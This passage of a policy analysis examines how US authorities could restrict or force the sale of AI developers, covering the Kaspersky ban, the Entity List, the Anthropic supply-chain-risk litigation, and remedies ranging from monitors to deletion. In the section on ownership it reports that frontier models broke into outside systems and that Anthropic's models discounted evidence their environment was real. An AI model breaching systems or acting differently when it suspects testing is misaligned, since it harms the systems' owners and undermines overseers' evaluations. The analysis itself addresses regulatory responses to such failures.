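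### Banning sales to Americans

The government could restrict private use through the Commerce Department's rules on information and communications technology. Commerce can act when a supplier is owned by, controlled by or subject to the jurisdiction of a foreign adversary, and a transaction poses an "undue or unacceptable risk". DeepSeek and Moonshot meet the first condition because they are in China. The rules depend on an emergency that President Trump declared in May 2019, which now runs until May 15, 2027, according to the rule-tracking service PRIA.

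Commerce used these rules against Kaspersky in June 2024. It barred new sales to Americans from July 20 and software updates from September 29, and it also barred other companies from reselling Kaspersky's software or building it into their own products. People who already had the software could lawfully keep using it. But antivirus software without updates soon stops recognising new threats, so the ban gave them a strong reason to stop using it.

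Kaspersky closed its American business and handed its customers there to UltraAV, an American product. TechCrunch reported in September 2024 that some of them found UltraAV installed on their computers without their consent. The ban therefore had part of the effect of a forced sale, since an American company took over the customers while Kaspersky kept its technology.

A similar ban would work well against a Chinese chatbot, which depends on its developer every day, but less well against downloaded models. A hospital's copy of a DeepSeek model can keep summarising notes without updates, so Commerce would have to prohibit using the model as well as supplying it. A company facing a ban can respond to Commerce's preliminary findings and challenge the final decision in court, where the exemption for informational materials might help it.

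### The Entity List

The Entity List restricts exports to companies that American officials believe are acting against US national security or foreign policy. Officials from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes the Treasury decide which companies to add. Suppliers need a licence to send a listed company American goods, software or technology. The company can ask to be removed, but export control law rules out most ordinary court challenges.

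Zhipu's experience suggests the Entity List does little to keep a Chinese model out of the United States. Commerce added Zhipu in January 2025, saying the company was helping to modernise China's military through AI research. Zhipu later published GLM-5.2, which American companies such as Coinbase have used. The listing restricts what Americans may send to Zhipu but doesn't stop them from downloading its models. It may have slowed Zhipu by making chips harder to get, but Zhipu has kept releasing capable models.

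The Trump administration has been reluctant to go further. Officials shelved four measures against Chinese models in 2025, according to Axios, and in June 2026 the administration reportedly held back an Entity List decision on Chinese AI laboratories.

### When the target was Anthropic

That same June, Commerce moved much faster against an American developer when it sent the letter that led Anthropic to suspend Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The letter concerned only foreign nationals' access. Export law can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country, so the location of the servers alone doesn't determine whether access counts as an export.

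A company with millions of users can't easily check each one's nationality, so an order about foreigners can cut off Americans too, as this one did. Anthropic launched Fable 5 on June 9 and Commerce revoked the directive on June 30, so the directive lasted less than three weeks. Because the government initially kept its reasons private, outsiders had no good way to judge whether the models were dangerous enough to justify it.

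In a dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic had asked for assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused to accept any restrictions. President Trump responded with a social media post telling every federal agency to "IMMEDIATELY CEASE" using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out, according to Polsinelli's *Executive Branch Targets Anthropic as Supply Chain Risk*. Mayer Brown reports that he also said contractors would lose the right to "any commercial activity with Anthropic", which goes well beyond what a FASCSA order is supposed to do.

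The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. One was FASCSA, which lets an agency head exclude a supplier from that agency's purchases without a government-wide order. If the agency head finds an urgent national security need, the agency can delay telling the supplier, according to Inside Government Contracts (2019). The other was an older military purchasing law, which covers sabotage by "an adversary" and so applies less clearly to an American company than FASCSA, which covers sabotage by "any person".

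Courts reached opposite results under the two laws. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that the designation under the military law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On September 25 the D.C. Circuit upheld the FASCSA designation two to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

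The government has a real concern, because a commander who depends on a model needs to know that the supplier won't change how it behaves during an operation. But every developer that hosts or updates its own model could make such a change, including those that accepted the Pentagon's terms. Anthropic differed from the others in its public disagreement about how the military could use Claude, which makes the charge of retaliation hard to dismiss. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* says the decision rests on a broad reading of FASCSA and suggests that contractors may now be more careful about publicising disputes with the Pentagon.

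### Speed and reversibility

Access orders usually take effect much sooner than forced sales. Times in the table run from the date the government announced or issued its decision, or the date the President signed the law.

| Measure | What had happened by the end | Days |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek order, 2026 | Purchases had to stop immediately | 0 |
| Kaspersky ban, 2024 | New sales had to stop | 30 |
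| Kaspersky ban, 2024 | Updates had to stop | 101 |
| Manus order, 2026 | Manus declared itself independent of Meta | 127 |
| Jupiter order, 2025 | A receiver replaced Suirui | 322 |
| PAFACA, 2024 | The TikTok sale closed | 638 |

The comparison slightly favours access orders because it uses legal deadlines for them but actual events for the sales. Nobody outside the government knows how many agencies have finished removing DeepSeek. Governments can also take a long time to decide. South Korea's foreign, trade and defence ministries blocked DeepSeek on their computers in February 2025, 17 months before Homeland Security acted.

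Access orders are also much easier to reverse. Commerce ended the Anthropic directive with one decision, whereas Manus's investors had to find $2 billion to undo Meta's purchase. A government that isn't sure how dangerous a model is can therefore suspend access, test the model and reverse its decision. But this also makes access orders easy to give up in negotiations. In September 2025, Commerce extended the Entity List's restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones, then suspended the extension six weeks later as part of a trade truce with China.

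### Reach and copied weights

A forced sale binds the owner, while an access order can bind the people who hold copies. This difference matters most for published weights. Selling Alibaba's Qwen business would not change the models Airbnb runs, but Commerce could in principle order Airbnb to stop using them. American businesses would then have to pay to replace models that work.

Neither an access order nor a forced sale can remove a model from a criminal's laptop or a Chinese military base. But the government knows where to find its own agencies and large American companies, and it can make them delete a model if they can tell that they have it.

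If a Chinese company has bought an American laboratory whose weights are still secret, banning the laboratory's products would work less well than changing its owner. A ban would protect customers but leave the owner free to learn the laboratory's methods and choose its next model. Officials would need to bar the owner from the laboratory's systems, as they did at Jupiter, and then force a sale.

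### Political misuse

Forced sales and access orders both leave room for political favours. Trump repeatedly postponed TikTok's ban and then decided which sale was good enough. Access orders give officials similar discretion over whom to name and when. Since June 30, 2026, the Pentagon has faced new limits on buying from companies on its list of Chinese military companies, according to Holland & Knight (2026). In February 2026, it added Alibaba and Baidu, two of China's main AI developers, to that list, then withdrew the new version within minutes without explanation, according to Bloomberg's *US Briefly Names Alibaba, Baidu as Firms Aiding China’s Military* (2026). Trump was expected to visit China two months later, though nothing public shows the trip was the reason.

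Officials will probably be more tempted to abuse access orders than forced sales, because they can issue an access order in a private letter without finding a buyer. An abusive forced sale would do more lasting harm, since a politically favoured buyer could keep the company long after the President left office. Anthropic lost its Pentagon business and, briefly, two of its models, but its owners kept control and its revenue kept growing.

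Congress could reduce the danger by requiring the government to publish its reasons for an order within days and by making the order lapse unless officials renew it. FASCSA already provides for court review and a yearly check, though neither prevented the Anthropic designation. A stricter law could also bar officials from treating a supplier's public criticism or refusal of a contract term as evidence of a security risk.

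## Whether a new owner would make an unsafe developer safer

Several American states and the European Union have passed safety laws for AI developers, but none of the main ones lets a government force an owner to sell. Supporters of forced sales for persistent violators would need a new law. They would also have to show that a new owner would run the developer more safely, and experience in other industries provides limited support for that claim.

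### What the safety laws allow

California's SB 53 punishes safety violations with fines that only the state attorney general can seek, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). The act gives a stronger remedy to employees who manage serious safety risks. If a developer retaliates against them for warning about a catastrophic danger, they can ask a court to stop it.

The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* bars large developers from training or operating a frontier model in the state from January 2027 unless they file a disclosure statement. A privately held developer must list everyone who owns 5 percent or more of it, and must file again if ownership of the model changes. But the act doesn't let officials reject an owner, and the penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* has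 a similar rule and also requires yearly outside audits. Neither law lets private citizens sue over violations, as WSGR Data Advisor notes, so victims couldn't use them to ask a court for a change of control.

The European Commission can act against a model without changing who owns its provider. Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, it can ask the provider to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* treats this as the most extreme measure available.

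The three leading bills in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a draft SAFE AI Act, would all let a new regulator in the Commerce Department block dangerous models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). MONITOR would also require a developer to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues describe no power to force a sale.

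The July version of the FRONTIER Act, since revised, would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model's release, further development or use inside the company after finding an imminent catastrophic risk (Office of Rep. Trahan, *The FRONTIER Act*, 2026). A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and renewing it would require a new finding. The maximum penalty would be $10 million per violation per day (Office of Rep. Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026).

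That order would also bind anyone who later took over the developer. It would cover modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs. The drafters evidently expected a dangerous model to stay dangerous under a new owner.

Other proposals are weaker or have stalled. Under a draft that Anthropic circulated in Congress, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court to block a model, and the court would have to consider the harm to the developer, according to *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026). Anthropic has promised to revise part of the draft. *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026) reports that senators also discussed letting the Commerce Secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. Those talks had stalled by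 late September, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

### What happens to offenders in other industries

The three state laws leave remedies under other laws in place. Antitrust law is the most obvious source of a forced sale, and *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper* (Vaheesan, 2026) notes that the Supreme Court has called divestiture the most effective antitrust remedy. But antitrust litigation is slow. In the Google search case, the government sued in October 2020, won on liability in August 2024 and lost its request for a sale of Chrome in September 2025.

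Judge Amit Mehta refused to order the sale of Chrome partly because Google hadn't used it to carry out its illegal restraints. A judge who reasoned the same way about an AI developer would ask whether the owners had caused the safety violations. If the cause was a badly isolated test network, the judge would probably order the developer to fix it.

The Justice Department and Google have both appealed the Chrome decision and asked the D.C. Circuit to hear arguments as soon as December 9, 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. The government's July brief attacked Mehta's decision to let Google keep sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). Public Knowledge, an advocacy group, asked the court to order a sale of Chrome, according to MediaPost's *Google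 Should Be Forced To Shed Chrome, Advocacy Group Argues* (2026). In the separate advertising case, the Justice Department has left room to appeal Judge Brinkema's refusal to order a breakup, according to Law360's *DOJ Touts 'Substantial' Ad Tech Fix, Leaves Room For Appeal*.

Bank regulators can move much faster. They can close a bank if it is insolvent, is in an unsafe condition, or has wilfully violated a final order to stop a dangerous practice. California closed Silicon Valley Bank on March 10, 2023, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation became its receiver. By March 27, First Citizens Bank had taken over most of the business, buying about $72 billion of assets at a discount of $16.5 billion. The deposit insurance fund absorbed the losses. An AI regulator would have no such fund to keep a developer running, and no measure of danger as simple as a bank's capital.

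Regulators can also discipline a bank without closing it. They can ban a manager from the industry for continuing disregard of a bank's safety if they also prove misconduct and its effects. They can stop a bank from growing too, as the Federal Reserve did in February 2018 after Wells Fargo had repeatedly mistreated customers. It capped the bank's assets at their level at the end of 2017 until the bank improved its governance, and the cap lasted until June 2025. A similar order could limit the computing power an AI developer uses for training, which would hurt its owners without requiring a buyer.

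California's treatment of the power company PG&E is an even closer parallel, because the problem was repeated danger to the public. In 2020, PG&E pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter over a wildfire started by its equipment. That year the state's utilities regulator adopted six steps for dealing with further failures, ranging from extra reporting, through an outside monitor and a receiver, to possible loss of PG&E's operating licence. The legislature also created a way for a nonprofit to take over the company. In April 2021 the regulator put PG&E on the first step for neglecting tree clearance near its riskiest lines, and ended that supervision in December 2022. PG&E kept its owners, so the case is a good model for escalating penalties but is not evidence of what a new owner would have done.

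The harshest remedies end the business. Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, lets its attorney general ask a court to revoke the charter of a company that abuses its powers. Courts are reluctant to dissolve organizations. In 2020 New York's attorney general sued to dissolve the National Rifle Association, a nonprofit gun-rights group, over its executives' misuse of money. A judge rejected dissolution in 2022 and in 2024 barred the group's former leader from paid positions there for ten years.

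Losing the right to operate can also destroy a company before anyone can correct a mistake. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen stopped auditing public companies in 2002, after a jury convicted it of obstructing justice in the Enron scandal. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then the firm had almost disappeared. Many of its staff and clients had moved to the four remaining large accounting firms.

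The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, has instead made companies delete models. In 2021 it settled with Everalbum, a photo app that had used customers' pictures to develop face recognition without proper consent. Everalbum had to delete the resulting models and algorithms and confirm under oath that it had. The FTC reached a similar settlement in 2022 with the weight-loss company WW over children's data.

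Deletion removes the model, which a sale can't do. But the FTC's deletion orders came from cases about misused data, and the companies agreed to them, so the orders are weak precedents for making a developer delete a model because it is dangerous. The FTC would have a better case against a developer that had lied to customers about its safety practices.

### When the owner is the cause

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have all had models break into outside systems, and they have very different owners. Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta through special shares, and Google's two founders dominate the votes at its parent company. A nonprofit foundation has appointed OpenAI's board since a 2025 restructuring, while a trust elects most of Anthropic's. Since similar failures happened under such different arrangements, ownership probably isn't the main cause. All four owners may have been careless,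 but in that case selling one of these developers to another's owner wouldn't help.

Some of the causes are technical. Anthropic found that its models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. A buyer would get the same weights, so the models would behave the same way at first. The buyer could retrain them, but it would probably rely on the same researchers and similar methods.

A new owner would still face pressure from competitors. A developer that delays a release for more tests can lose customers to one that doesn't, whoever owns it. A buyer that has just paid hundreds of billions of dollars may be in even more of a hurry to release. Rules requiring every developer to run the same tests would reduce this pressure more than a sale would.

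A sale makes more sense if the owners keep overruling people who want to follow the rules. Suppose the safety team asks for two weeks to isolate a test network, the chief executive refuses because a rival is about to release a model, and the board supports the refusal. If this happens again after a regulator's warning, emails and board minutes would show who was responsible. If rivals' records showed that they had fixed the same fault after one incident, the developer couldn't plausibly blame the technology.

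Even then, the disruption of a sale could do harm. Suppose a developer commits ten serious violations a year, and a sale would prevent all those caused by the old owners but make the rest 25 percent more common. If the old owners caused two, the other eight would rise to ten, the same total as before. The sale would therefore help only if the old owners caused more than two. If the new owner prevented only half of the violations the old owners caused, they must have caused more than four for the sale to help. These numbers are invented, but a regulator should make a similar estimate before ordering a sale.

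New leaders don't always make a company safer either. Boeing's board replaced its chief executive in December 2019 after two crashes of the 737 MAX killed 346 people. In January 2024 a panel blew off another MAX in flight because workers at Boeing's factory had not reinstalled the bolts that held it in place.

### What selling control of Anthropic would mean

Buying Anthropic's ordinary shares wouldn't give anyone control while the founders' company holds a special share that carries 50.1 percent of the vote on most matters. The founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity, and Fortune reported in October 2026 that they could do so without losing that voting power.

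A court could order the founders' company to sell the special share, but this would be a poor way to make Anthropic safer. The share carries no right to profits, so a buyer would be paying only for power and would lose no earnings from the share if Anthropic did badly. The buyer might try to recover its money by using the votes for its own benefit, perhaps to support a merger with another company it owned.

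The court could cancel the share instead. Ordinary shareholders would then have all of the vote on those matters, up from 49.9 percent. These shareholders have included Amazon and Google, which both compete with Anthropic in AI. The trust would still elect most of the directors, so the order might not change who supervises the managers.

An order that also abolished the trust would transfer more power, but possibly to the wrong people. The trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic, whereas ordinary shareholders profit when it sells more. If commercial pressure caused the violations, removing the trust could make them worse. The break-ins happened while the trust was in place, so it doesn't guarantee safety, but that isn't a reason to expect shareholders to do better.

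Keeping the structure and changing the people would be simpler. A court could give the founders' vote to an independent trustee for two years and replace directors who had ignored violations. According to Fortune, the founders' control also ends if their holding company has fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days. If Congress let an AI regulator ban individual managers, and a ban also removed them from the holding company, banning five founders could end their control without a sale, but the regulator would have to prove a case against each of them.

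Existing disclosure rules might not show who controls Anthropic. New York and Illinois require a publicly traded developer to list only those who own an interest of 50 percent or more. Neither law makes clear whether holding 50.1 percent of the votes, with no share of the profits, counts as owning such an interest.

### Who could buy a frontier developer

Hardly any company could pay $1.75 trillion for Anthropic, even with its own shares. Vodafone's purchase of Mannesmann in 2000, for many years the largest takeover in history, cost roughly $200 billion. The likeliest buyers are technology giants that already compete with Anthropic or supply its chips and computing.

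Selling to a rival would greatly increase concentration. Regulators often measure this with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of companies' market shares. If four developers each had 25 percent of a market, the index would be 4 × 25², or 2,500. If two of them merged, it would rise by 1,250 to 50² + 25² + 25², or 3,750. Under the 2023 federal merger guidelines, regulators presume a merger is harmful if it raises the index by more than 100 to a level above 1,800.

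If a competitor bought the developer, the three remaining companies might race each other less than four did, but one company's mistakes would then affect half the market. The government would also have rewarded the buyer for another company's violations, and competitors might start lobbying for forced sales.

A split-off doesn't require a rich buyer. When AT&T broke up in 1984 under an antitrust settlement, its shareholders received shares in seven new regional telephone companies. A court could separate Google's or Meta's AI business from its parent in the same way. This could improve safety if the parent had been pushing unsafe models into its other products. It would do little at Anthropic, which is already a separate company.

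Splitting off only a dangerous unit is less promising. If a developer's hacking team and chatbot team build on the same base model, each company may need a copy of the weights after the split, leaving two companies to protect them instead of one. The court could instead make the hacking unit buy access to the model through the other company's servers, but the two would remain closely tied.

### Keeping the staff and securing the weights

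A new owner also needs the developer's staff, who can refuse to cooperate. After OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, many of them for Microsoft. Altman was back within five days. A court order would be harder to reverse than the board's decision, but employees in California could still leave, because the state doesn't enforce most agreements that stop them from joining a competitor.

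Safety staff might respond to a sale differently from other employees. If the old owners had been overruling them, they would have good reason to stay under better ones. If the buyer was a rival with a smaller safety team, they might expect to lose their jobs. The divestiture order could require the buyer to keep the safety team's budget, pay bonuses to those who stayed and let the team's head report directly to the regulator, but it couldn't make anyone stay.

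The sale creates security risks because bidders will want to examine the models. Bidders should test the models through the developer's servers and never receive the files. Selling the company's shares is usually safest because it can leave the weights on the same machines under the same security team. If the buyer buys only the assets, engineers may have to copy the weights to new machines, and people at both companies may have access for a while. The regulator could keep the transfer logs itself and require two people to approve every copy.

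A temporary receiver avoids several of these problems because the company doesn't need a buyer at once, it stays independent of its rivals, and the weights stay where they are. But a receiver who specialises in restructuring, like Jupiter's, may know little about testing AI models and would need technical staff as well as funding. It might work better to appoint a monitor who could veto unsafe tests and releases while the existing managers ran everything else.

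### Which remedy to try first

The table lists remedies in the order a regulator should usually consider them. The earlier ones address narrower problems and are easier to undo.

| Remedy | What it would fix | What it would leave |
|---|---|---|
| Suspend the model | Immediate danger from that model | The practices that produced it |
| Order corrections and appoint a monitor | Faulty tests, weak security and poor reporting | Owners who resist every change |
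| Cap training compute | Growth that outpaces safety work | Danger from existing models |
| Ban individual managers | Leaders who overrule safety staff | Owners who appoint similar replacements |
| Appoint a temporary receiver | Refusal to obey earlier orders | Technical faults, and the old owners' eventual return |
| Delete the model | A model that no safeguard can make safe | Copies elsewhere and the ability to train another |
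| Split off the AI business | Pressure from a parent company | Competition with other developers |
| Sell control | Owners who keep choosing reckless managers | The same models and much the same methods |
| Revoke the licence or charter | The company's ability to operate | Copied weights, and staff who join rivals |

A regulator should sometimes skip steps on the list. If a model could help someone release a virus next week, the regulator should order its suspension that day, and perhaps its deletion soon afterwards. If an owner openly defies a suspension, that might justify appointing a receiver at once.

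A forced sale comes after other remedies because it depends most on guessing how people who aren't yet in charge will behave. It becomes reasonable if a regulator has already banned the responsible managers, the owners have replaced them with people who repeat the violations, and a buyer with a better safety record is available. For the largest developers, such a buyer may not exist. The regulator would then do better to transfer the owners' voting rights to independent trustees than to sell them to the highest bidder.
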